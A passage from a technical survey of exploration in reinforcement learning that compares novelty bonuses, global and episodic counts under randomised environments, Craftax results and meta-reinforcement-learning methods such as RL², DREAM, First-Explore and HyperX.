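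This fits derailment well, but grasping is difficult anyway, and the counts can't distinguish movements that random actions spoiled from movements the policy never properly learned. Running the same agent with less random variation would help to tell them apart.

Go-Explore avoids derailment by first returning to a chosen state without deliberate random actions, and then exploring from there. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested the second step separately by switching it on and off within one algorithm. Agents that explored after arriving reached more varied states and performed better, both in grid mazes and in simulated continuous control.

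### Keys worth saving

A novelty bonus can work as intended and still lead the agent away from the task. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors but only four keys. Each key can open any door but works only once. The player must open the two final doors to finish the level, so they have to save two keys by leaving two of the easier doors shut, even though opening those doors would bring an immediate reward.

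An agent with a novelty bonus has reason to open an easy door because doing so earns points and leads to new places. Saving the key earns nothing immediately. Reaching the final doors with two keys would earn a novelty bonus, but only after the agent has already saved both. Burda and colleagues found that their RND agent had too little incentive to try saving the keys and only rarely did so by chance. They concluded that the bonus handles local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

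Tasks that require backtracking cause a similar difficulty. If the agent finds a key at one end of a long corridor and the locked door is at the other, it has to walk back through places where the bonus has mostly gone. Catacora Ocana and colleagues list retracing steps and irrelevant moving objects as weaknesses of RND.

The agent may also seek novelty that is of no use. Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and continue to look novel.

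*Pitfall!* also deducts a few points for many actions, and its 32 positive rewards are scattered over 255 rooms. Agents without a bonus learn to stand still or stay near the start, where they lose nothing. A bonus can offset the penalties near the start, but the first positive reward is several rooms away, and each room requires its own sequence of actions. The agent has to cross those rooms before it gets a positive reward for choosing one route over another.

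A robot's reward function can have the same effect. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster and loses reward when it is damaged. Early in training, the robot is much more likely to damage itself by moving around than to find anyone, so it learns not to search.

### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Much of the evidence for exploration bonuses comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether that evidence applies to other games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, a fuller version of *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*.

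The researchers compared four bonuses: RND, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. The baselines were an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions and one called NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights. Every agent used the Rainbow learning algorithm with the same settings and trained for 200 million frames, in games that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge* and averaged results over five runs.

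The table gives the final scores on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards.

| Game | Random actions only | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
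| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −16 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, three of the four bonuses raised the score about sixfold. On the other six games, no bonus clearly improved on occasional random actions, and on *Gravitar* all four did worse. The *Private Eye* scores are too unstable to rank the methods. For example, the PixelCNN bonus averaged 26,765 halfway through training and less than half that at the end.

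How much a bonus appears to help depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In Burda and colleagues' original experiments, RND scored 1,859 on Venture, and the same agent without a bonus scored zero. Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus, exploring only through random actions.

Some of these games are therefore no longer good tests of exploration. Freeway scores are already close to the maximum of 34, so a bonus can add little. This ceiling doesn't explain the results in Private Eye or Solaris, where average human players score about 69,600 and 12,300.

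Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them on about as many, and the gains were not concentrated in the hard-exploration games. CTS raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028 but lowered it on Up'n Down from 38,976 to 14,959. Only NoisyNets, which has no bonus, improved scores much overall.

Tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* might have favoured bonuses that were too strong for other games, so Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five different games. Both still did well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and scores rose on the five tuning games, but neither method did better on other easy games. When agents trained for a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* benefited. The researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress.

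They also suggest why a stronger learning algorithm might make bonuses redundant. Rainbow stores past transitions and trains more often on the ones it has most to learn from, so it can learn from a rare reward without visiting it repeatedly. But this helps only after the agent has reached the reward. On *Pitfall!*, where every method averaged below zero, the stored transitions may have included no positive reward.

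## What happens to exploration bonuses when the environment is randomised?

An Atari game has the same map in every episode, so an agent that has searched a room and found nothing loses little if the bonus for that room fades. It can lose more under domain randomisation, because a room that was empty in one episode may hold the reward in the next.

### A familiar corner in an unfamiliar building

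Suppose a robot searches buildings whose layout changes every episode. Its global bonus for visiting a position on the floor plan is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that position across all episodes. After 10,000 visits to the north-east corner, another visit there earns only 0.01. In the current building, that corner may be behind a door the robot has never opened, and the reward may be there too, but the bonus is still 0.01 because N includes visits in other buildings.

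One fix is to keep separate counts for each building. If the simulator uses only three buildings, this amounts to three global bonuses. If every building appears just once, the counts start from zero in every episode, so the bonus becomes episodic.

The simplest episodic bonus that Henaff and colleagues tested is

b(s) = 1 if N_e(ψ(s)) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here ψ(s) is the feature of the state that the program counts, such as the agent's position, and N_e is the number of times that feature has occurred in the current episode, including the current step. The robot earns a bonus of 1 for its first visit to the north-east corner in every episode, however long it has been training.

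### RIDE, NovelD and E3B

Researchers developed several more elaborate episodic bonuses for games that generate a new map each time. RIDE (2020) rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings:

b(s_t) = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N_e(s_t)

The features φ come from inverse and forward models, as in the intrinsic curiosity module. Opening a door typically changes the features more than walking into a wall, so it gets a larger bonus. Dividing by √N_e reduces the bonus for going back and forth between the same few states.

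NovelD (2021) rewards the agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

b(s_t, s_{t+1}) = max(0, b_RND(s_{t+1}) − c · b_RND(s_t)) if N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1, and 0 otherwise

NovelD is partly global and partly episodic, because the RND bonus is global but the condition on N_e limits the reward to the first visit to a state in each episode. Henaff and colleagues set c to 0.1.

Both formulas count exact states, which fails when states never repeat. If the screen shows a running clock, for example, every state is new and N_e is always 1. E3B (2022) avoids counting by comparing the current features with all those from earlier in the episode:

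b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = λI + Σ φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier steps of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant (0.1 in the experiments). C grows in the directions that the episode's features have already covered, so its inverse makes the bonus small there.

Suppose the features record only which room the agent is in, with a 1 for that room and a 0 for every other. The bonus is 1/(n + 0.1), where n is the number of earlier steps the agent has spent in the room this episode. The first step there earns 10, the second 0.91 and the third 0.48. With learned features, states that merely resemble earlier ones also earn less.

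### From one map to unlimited maps

Henaff and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus in MiniHack, a collection of small tasks built from the dungeon game NetHack. In their main task, MultiRoom, the agent must pass through six rooms to reach a goal. It earns a reward only at the goal, and touching one of the lava walls ends the episode. Without a bonus, agents scored close to zero.

The researchers counted the agent's positions, trained each agent for 50 million steps and varied the number of maps. The simulator picked one map at random for each episode. The table gives the average reward over five runs and the spread between them.

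| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

The global bonus worked better than the episodic bonus on a single map but didn't help on ten. The agent could practise many times on each of the ten maps, so an endless supply of new maps doesn't explain the failure. The episodic bonus worked about equally well regardless of the number of maps, given the variation between runs.

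Two harder versions of the task gave similar results. When the agent had to kick down doors, going from one map to unlimited maps lowered the score from 0.72 to −0.23 with the global bonus, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 with the episodic bonus. With moving monsters, the score fell from 0.99 to zero with the global bonus and stayed at about 0.75 with the episodic bonus.

### When the episodic bonus fails

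Now suppose the map never changes and has ten corridors, each of which takes a whole episode to cross, with a reward at the end of one. An episodic bonus is the same for crossing any corridor, so an agent that learns to cross one has no reason to try another, and the chance that it has picked the right one is one in ten. A global bonus shrinks in corridors the agent has already crossed, which encourages it to try the rest. This shrinking can contribute to detachment, but here it helps the agent move on.

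On a MiniHack task with a single fixed map of rooms and corridors, many of them dead ends, the global bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, with a spread of 0.68 between runs.

The global bonus can also succeed when the map changes every episode. In the KeyRoom task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach the exit, all of which move between episodes. Neither bonus solved the task by counting positions. When Henaff and colleagues instead counted the game's text messages, such as "This door is locked", the global bonus scored 0.97 and the episodic bonus 0.89 with unlimited maps.

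They also counted messages in MultiRoom with unlimited maps. The global bonus scored 0.99, up from 0.00 when it counted positions on the same task with the same learning algorithm. The episodic bonus scored 0.59, with large differences between runs.

### Do the valuable states stay in the same place?

Henaff and colleagues explain all these results by asking how much the value of a feature changes between contexts. For a feature z in context c, they define its value as

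V*_c(z) = the lowest V*(s) among the reachable states s with ψ(s) = z

where V*(s) is the best return the agent could still get from state s. They use the lowest value so that a high-value feature guarantees a high-value state.

If z is a position in MultiRoom, its value depends on its distance from the goal. The goal moves with every map, so a position next to it in one map may be far from it in another. The value hardly changes between maps if z is a message, because "The door opens!" always means that the agent has reached another room.

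A global bonus makes the agent visit one part of the feature space after another as the earlier parts lose their bonus. If the valuable features are the same in every context, the agent eventually reaches them, and what it learns there applies to every context. If they differ between contexts, the agent may already have used up the bonus for the features that matter in the current one. An episodic bonus avoids this by rewarding the agent for covering the whole feature space in every episode. Covering the whole space each time is harder, and may be impossible in a short episode.

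Henaff and colleagues measured how much values change between maps by calculating the average cosine similarity between pairs of maps, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern of values and 0 when the patterns don't overlap. In MultiRoom with unlimited maps, the similarity was 0.198 for positions and 0.951 for messages. For messages in KeyRoom, it was 0.991. The similarity for positions fell from 1 with one map to 0.465 with three, 0.358 with five and 0.278 with ten, and the score of the global bonus fell with it.

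This fits the explanation well, but the last set of figures comes from a single task, and Henaff and colleagues don't give a similarity threshold below which a global bonus fails. Calculating the similarity also requires the best possible return from every state, which nobody knows for an unsolved task. In practice, an engineer has to judge whether the valuable features will stay the same across environments.

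### Multiplying the two bonuses

An engineer who can't tell whether a global or an episodic count-based bonus suits the task may be able to use both. Henaff and colleagues multiplied the two, so that the agent receives 1/√N on its first visit to a position in an episode and nothing on later visits, where N counts visits across all episodes. In the fixed map of corridors, the agent gets the full episodic part whichever corridor it takes, so the global part determines which corridor gives the largest bonus. In MultiRoom, the agent visits positions fairly evenly over many maps, so the global part is similar everywhere and the episodic part guides the agent.

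| Task | Feature counted | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, unlimited maps | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors, one map | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom, unlimited maps | Message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MultiRoom, unlimited maps | Message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The product was never far below the better of the two bonuses. Further tests on 16 MiniHack tasks used no hand-picked features. Multiplying E3B by RND or by the global part of NovelD clearly improved on E3B alone, but adding the bonuses didn't. This is probably because the global bonus shrinks during training and the episodic bonus doesn't, so the episodic bonus soon outweighs the global one in a sum. In a product, the global part still affects which states get a larger reward, however small it becomes.

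Tests with camera and game images showed the same trade-off, though with only three runs per method. In Habitat, a simulator of scanned indoor spaces, agents trained on the bonus alone in 800 spaces and were then scored on how much of an unfamiliar space they saw. E3B did well, while RND and the intrinsic curiosity module did poorly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the map is fixed, RND did well and E3B did poorly. Multiplying the E3B and RND bonuses nearly matched RND alone on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but scored between them in Habitat.

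### Does changing the friction do the same damage?

These contexts are all different maps or buildings. Domain randomisation for robots more often changes friction, mass or delay, which may not change which states are valuable. If the task is to open a door, a hinge angle of 90 degrees is worth about the same whether the hinge is stiff or loose, so a global bonus based on hinge angle should still work when stiffness is randomised.

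Schwarke and colleagues' door-opening robot supports this, because it often learned its task with RND, a global bonus, even though the door's stiffness varied. The features used to compute that bonus also left out the robot's position in the room, so changing where the robot started did not change which features were valuable.

Moving an object is more like changing the map. In the peg task, the hole is in a different place each episode, so a global count of the peg's positions on the plate could fail as it did in MultiRoom. Counting the peg's position relative to the hole should avoid this, because the most valuable relative position is the same in every episode. Only the simulator needs access to this relative position, as with the door handle's angle.

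Randomised physics could still weaken a global count bonus if some contexts are much easier than others. Suppose a robot can step onto a ledge from rough ground but needs a run-up on ice. Once it has reached the ledge 10,000 times on rough ground, the global bonus for reaching it is 0.01 on ice too, where the robot may never have managed it. A simple episodic bonus would still be 1. The small global bonus matters less if the robot has already found the task reward on rough ground and can learn from that.

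A direct test would be to train the same robot under fixed and randomised physics, using a global, an episodic and a combined bonus in each case. Schwarke and colleagues did not make this comparison in their door experiment, and Henaff and colleagues varied the maps but not the friction or mass. The case for using global bonuses with randomised physics therefore depends on the value explanation and on a robot that succeeded but was not compared with one trained using an episodic bonus.

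### Craftax, where neither kind of bonus helped

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) introduced a much larger test with a new world in every episode. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights through nine floors, from an open landscape down to a final boss. The effect of each potion colour changes between episodes, so the player has to discover it each time. There are 65 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, for a total of 226 points. One of the game's creators first completed them all after about five hours of play, with unlimited time to pause and think.

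Matthews and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps, which is more than six years of play at human speed. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alone and with one of three exploration bonuses (RND, the intrinsic curiosity module or E3B), and ran each version ten times. No bonus improved on plain PPO, and E3B significantly lowered the return. A version of PPO with memory and no bonus did best, but it rarely even approached the second underground floor, and training for ten billion steps barely helped.

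The value explanation concerns tasks where an agent without a bonus finds nothing, so it does not favour E3B in Craftax. Every Craftax world is new, but the agent can earn points within moments by collecting wood. Matthews and colleagues suspect that these frequent rewards were enough to learn from and that the bonuses distracted the agents. E3B still changed what the agent tried. Its agent was the most successful at growing and eating a plant, one of the hardest achievements in the simpler game that Craftax extends.

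Craftax gives the agent plenty of easy rewards before it reaches the hard-exploration task on the lower levels, where rewards are much harder to reach. *SCALAR* (2026) reports that most of the methods it compared enter the first dungeon in 80% to 95% of episodes, partly because the surface world is small enough to find the stairs by chance. To enter the mines below, the player must kill eight orcs. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) explains that the mines are completely dark, so the player must bring torches.

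Matthews and colleagues also compared automatic curricula, which choose or edit the training worlds to suit the agent, with domain randomisation, which here meant drawing worlds at random from the game's usual generator. Only one curriculum, prioritised level replay, clearly beat domain randomisation. Agents trained with a curriculum that swapped pieces of the map reached the mines in 1% of the edited worlds but almost never in ordinary ones. The test worlds came from the same generator as the random training worlds, which favours plain randomisation.

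### Craftax scores in 2025 and 2026

Later results with a billion steps give the same picture for RND. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, ran each method five times and reported the share of the maximum 226 points:

| Method | No reward for varied actions | With a reward for varied actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
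| PPO with RND | 9.62% | 11.68% |

Rewarding the agent for varying its actions added about two percentage points, while the novelty bonus added almost nothing. The paper's own method, which uses no bonus and scores a policy by the best of several imagined attempts, reached 11.87%. The comparison left out PPO with memory, the strongest method in 2024, so these aren't necessarily the best scores for a billion steps.

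Progress has been faster on a separate challenge that allows only a million steps. The best result was 2.3% of the maximum score until *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) raised it to 5.44%. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reached 7.09%, or about 16 points. Both methods train the agent partly inside a learned model of the game, so it learns more from each real step.

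Reaching the deeper floors has depended more on changing the training worlds. In Mitsides, Faldor and Cully's *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model writes code for new versions of Craftax, based on what the agent can already do. For example, it can give the player better equipment or put a particular enemy nearby. The agent always spends a fifth of its training in the ordinary game. Its average return was 17% higher than the strongest rival method's, and it sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained with the other methods never won.

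Even so, no method had solved Craftax by May 2026, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that the achievements may be too sparse to learn from, whereas the 2024 paper suggested that the rewards were dense enough without a bonus. Both can be true, because rewards are frequent on the surface and rare in the mines. As an alternative, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues give the agent 512 smaller goals, such as standing next to a furnace or carrying five pieces of wood, and the agent learns about all of them from every step.

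### Exploring more can prepare a policy for new environments

Exploration during training can also help after the agent has found the reward. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner, four steps away. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away.

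They compared two ways of exploring, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each. One agent usually took the action that looked best and occasionally took a random one. The other chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where Q is the estimated return, t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is close to a count-based bonus, but it affects only the choice of action and is not added to the reward.

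Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the test start, the agent that used counts to explore reliably took the best route, while the other agent often did not. An agent that has found a four-step route along one edge has little reason to visit the far side of the grid, so it may never learn what to do there.

A robot could benefit in a similar way. If the real floor is more slippery than expected, a leg may end up in a position that rarely occurred in simulation. A policy that had explored such positions in training could have learned to recover from them.

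Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with a method called EDE, which has to handle uncertainty that randomisation creates and more data can't remove. If the agent can't tell which context it is in, the same observation may lead to a return of 1 in half of the contexts and 0 in the others. An agent that seeks out uncertainty may keep returning to that observation, as it would to a noisy television.

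EDE trains several networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over returns. The agent explores where these distributions disagree, regardless of how wide each one is. In the example, all the networks should eventually predict equal chances of 0 and 1, so they agree and the agent moves on.

On Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, EDE achieved nearly three times the median test score of the learning algorithm it builds on. Adding an older method that sought out every kind of uncertainty made the same algorithm perform worse. The researchers tuned EDE on only one of the games, which makes the overall improvement more convincing.

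They also tested EDE on Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax extends. Changing only how an existing agent explored raised its score after a million steps from 4.3% to 11.7%. Crafter also generates a new world for every training episode, so this tests learning across many worlds, not coping with an unfamiliar kind of world. Better exploration may mainly have saved training time, since Matthews and colleagues found that plain PPO gets about 90% of the maximum return in their fast version of Crafter after a billion steps, which takes less than an hour.

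*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) argues that exploration can help even in test states the agent could never have reached in training. The method starts training from a wider range of states.

This is consistent with the Craftax results because EDE does not add a novelty bonus to the reward. The agent in the grid also has an easier problem than a robot in an unfamiliar building. It can see which square it is in, and the goal never moves, so after training it only has to know the right action for each square and does not need to search.

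## Does training on varied tasks teach a policy to explore after deployment?

A robot feeling for a cube in an unfamiliar box has to search, unlike the agent in Jiang and colleagues' grid. Training on many tasks where different things are hidden can teach a robot to search, but often gets stuck on a policy that doesn't.

### A learning algorithm inside a memory

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy across many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A simple and influential version comes from *RL²* (2016). It uses a recurrent neural network, whose internal activations carry information from one step to the next. Training repeats three steps:

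1. The simulator draws a task, such as a kitchen with the pots in a particular cabinet.
2. The policy plays K episodes of that task. Its memory carries over from each episode to the next, so it can use what it observed earlier.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward from all K episodes.

The policy's memory starts empty in each new task. After deployment the weights are fixed, so the policy adapts only through its memory. *RL²* describes this as a "fast" learning algorithm stored in the activations, which a "slow" algorithm creates by training the weights.

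If G_i is the return from episode i, the objective is

J(π) = E_{c∼p}[ G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K ]

With K = 1 and contexts that differ in friction or mass, this is domain randomisation with a history-dependent policy. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with larger K, the policy has a reason to explore early because what it learns can help it in later episodes.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three doors. One door, chosen at random for each task, hides a reward of 1, and the agent can try one door per episode. An agent that forgets everything between episodes succeeds a third of the time. An agent with a memory can skip the doors that failed and return to the one that worked.

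| Episodes per task | Average total without memory | Average total with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9 |

On small problems, RL² performed about as well as theoretically optimal algorithms. On larger ones, the slow algorithm that trains the weights was an immediate bottleneck. The theorem that an optimal policy would explore doesn't address this bottleneck, because it assumes that training finds that policy.

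### A cook who can't find the ingredients

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes one way the training gets stuck. A robot chef benefits from finding the ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. If it happens to open the right fridge early in training, it can't yet cook what's inside, so it earns little reward. Training may then make it less likely to open that fridge again.

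Their smallest example has two decisions. In the first episode, one action reveals which action will earn a reward of 1 in the second, and the others reveal nothing. The agent estimates the value of the revealing action from the reward it earns afterwards, which is low until it has learned to use the information, so it takes that action mostly by accident. If there are eight actions and the agent chooses at random one time in ten, this happens about once in 80 trials.

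Their method, DREAM, avoids the problem by training two policies with different rewards. It relies on the simulator giving each training task an identification number.

- The *exploitation policy* receives a code, z, that a network computes from the task's number. It can learn to cook without searching because the code can tell it where the ingredients are. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes details that don't help, such as the colour of the walls.
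- The *exploration policy* doesn't receive the number or the code. It earns a reward for observations that make the code easier to guess:

r_t = log q(z | history to step t + 1) − log q(z | history to step t) − c

Here q is the probability that another network assigns to the correct code, and c is a small penalty for each step. If looking in a fridge raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is log 2 − c, or about 0.7 − c. The exploration policy gets this reward even if the exploitation policy can't cook yet.

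In a new task, the exploration policy runs for one episode. The network then estimates z from what the policy observed, and the exploitation policy uses that estimate. In a simple setting, Liu and colleagues prove that RL² needs more samples than DREAM to learn to explore, by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

DREAM was tested on a grid with four coloured buses, each of which led to a different possible goal, and the destinations changed between tasks. It learned to ride the coloured buses during its exploration episode and ignore grey ones that were never useful. Without the penalty on information in the task encoding z, it wasted time on the grey buses too. When the grid contained a map of the bus routes, DREAM went to the map. Two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together did no better than an agent that never explored.

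In a cooking task with hidden fridge contents, DREAM earned 3.8 times as much reward as a variant of RL². In a three-dimensional task, the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign giving the colour of the object to collect. Collecting the right object earned a reward of 1, and collecting the wrong one earned −1. Only DREAM learned to read the sign, while the end-to-end methods avoided the objects and earned about zero. Each result comes from three training runs.

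DREAM doesn't count the reward from the exploration episode. A robot that has to perform well from the start has no such free episode.

### When searching has an immediate cost

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) identifies a related problem that arises when rewards from every episode count. One of its tests is a maze with three visible objects. Each object has a 30% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1, and the agent can collect one per episode. Objects keep their values between episodes, so a good one is worth returning to.

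Trying an unknown object loses 0.4 on average. Suppose the agent has four episodes and, if the first object is good, manages to return to it in a fraction q of the other three. If it collects nothing else, its average total is

−0.4 + 0.3 × 3q = −0.4 + 0.9q

This is positive only if q is above 0.44. An untrained agent returns much less reliably than that, so it earns more by standing still. Training teaches it to stand still, and it never gets the practice it needs to return reliably.

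Norman and Clune's second test is a slot machine with several arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The others average zero across tasks, but in most tasks at least one of them gives more than 0.5. The third test is a dark room where the agent knows only its own position. Hidden spots give rewards between −4 and 2, so two thirds of them have negative rewards, but the agent can return to the good ones over ten episodes.

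The table gives average total rewards. VariBAD and HyperX are later methods that also train one policy on the total reward, but keep an explicit estimate of the current task. Thompson sampling is a standard slot-machine algorithm that draws a plausible value for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest value.

| Method | Slot machine | Dark room | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
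| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In four of five training runs on the slot machine, RL² learned to pull only the first arm, which earned exactly 50. In the maze, where the best possible average is at most 0.64, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot.

Two control experiments support the explanation. When the first arm gave a reward of zero instead of 0.5, RL² learned to explore and did well, even though less reward was available from the machine. When the spots in the dark room gave rewards between 0 and 2, all the methods moved around and earned reasonable totals. Both tasks still required memory and search, but searching no longer reduced immediate reward.

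First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploit policy learns to earn as much reward as it can in a single episode, using what the explore policy has found. The explore policy learns to produce episodes after which the exploit policy beats its previous best. It isn't penalised for earning little reward itself, so training doesn't push it to stand still. After training, the program tests different numbers of exploratory episodes and keeps the number that gives the highest total reward.

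Ignoring penalties during exploration could be dangerous on a real robot. Norman and Clune note that a robot chef trained this way might damage the kitchen while trying a new recipe. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty. The explore policy is also trained only to improve the next exploit episode, so it isn't rewarded for finding something that would be useful only after further exploration.

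### Exploration bonuses for learning to search

An exploration bonus can help training discover a good way to search. HyperX, from Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, adds two bonuses to the reward:

r + λ_h ‖f(s, b) − g(s, b)‖² + λ_e · (error in predicting the task)

The first bonus is random network distillation (RND), applied to the state s together with the agent's *belief* b, a list of numbers that summarises what it has learned about the current task. A familiar state counts as new when the agent's belief changes. But the beliefs mean little early in training, so the second bonus rewards the agent for visiting states where its belief still predicts the rewards or transitions badly. The weights on both bonuses fall during training so the final policy explores only as much as the task reward justifies.

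A grid with three rooms shows why the belief matters. Reaching the first goal, worth 1, unlocks a second worth 10 in an outer room, which unlocks a third worth 100 back in the middle room. VariBAD stopped at the first goal. With a novelty bonus based only on position, it found the second but didn't return to the middle room, because that room was already familiar. HyperX did return, because its bonus also depends on the agent's belief, which had changed when it found the second goal.

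In another test, a simulated running animal has to go either forwards or backwards, but gets no reward until it is more than five units from where it started. It has 200 steps to try one direction and turn round if that direction is wrong.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 |
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
| HyperX, both bonuses | 819.6 |
| HyperX, new state and belief only | 462 |
| HyperX, prediction error only | −0.7 |
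| Exact beliefs, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Exact beliefs, bonus for new states | 639 |
| Exact beliefs, bonus for new states and beliefs | 824 |

The agent with exact beliefs still failed without a bonus. Its beliefs captured everything its experience implied about the right direction, but its training never found the strategy that would produce evidence about that direction.

Bonuses can also lead an agent to explore despite a small penalty. In a task with a treasure hidden in tall grass, climbing a mountain carries a larger penalty per step than walking but reveals the treasure's position. VariBAD always learned to search the grass, whereas HyperX learned to climb the mountain in all ten runs. But HyperX did badly in Norman and Clune's tests. They argue that the task reward can still train the agent to avoid exploring, so a bonus that fades to zero helps more when rewards are rare than when exploration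 brings a large immediate penalty.

### When seeking reward is enough

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that agents often need no special incentive to explore. They propose that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if its tasks repeat for several episodes, its memory spans those episodes, and its training credits early actions for later rewards.

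These conditions were tested by fine-tuning a language model, Llama 3.2, to choose actions. In a slot machine with three arms, the payout rates stayed the same for n episodes on average and then changed. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches an agent that knows the best arm.

| Average episodes per task | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
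| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

The model also scored lower when it had less memory. Its score with 30 episodes fell to −0.052 when it could use only its last 32 tokens, the units in which it receives actions, observations and rewards. On a grid with a hidden goal and holes to avoid, its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

The third condition was not essential for the slot machine. A model trained to maximise only the current episode's reward still explored, with no appreciable loss. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its reward estimates vary like random draws from the plausible values, as in Thompson sampling, but they have no theory to establish this. On the grid, however, ignoring later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

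The grid agents also failed in ways that may not show up in averages. Some never found the goal. Others found one early by chance and stopped exploring, and some wasted time walking into walls.

These results don't contradict the failures of RL² as much as the title suggests. The training data came from uniformly random actions, so the model could not limit that data by failing to explore. The slot machine also had no safe arm whose reward the model would give up by exploring. RL² also learned to explore in Norman and Clune's slot machine once the safe arm gave no reward. Random actions would almost never succeed on the 20-step lock, so data from them would be of little use there.

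### A teacher who never has to look

Engineers can also use a simulator to train a policy with memory through *distillation*. They first train a privileged teacher, for example one that knows where an object is hidden. They then train a *student* that receives only the robot's own observations to imitate the teacher.

Distillation often works well. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, explain that it separates learning to interpret observations from learning to act, and tends to train faster and more stably than reinforcement learning without the hidden information. Their theory and walking experiments suggest that distillation competes best when movements have predictable results, and it became less competitive as they added more noise to the motors. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*,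 prove that distillation can be efficient when, roughly, the student can work out the hidden state from its history of observations. They also show that without such a condition it can fail to find a near-optimal policy.

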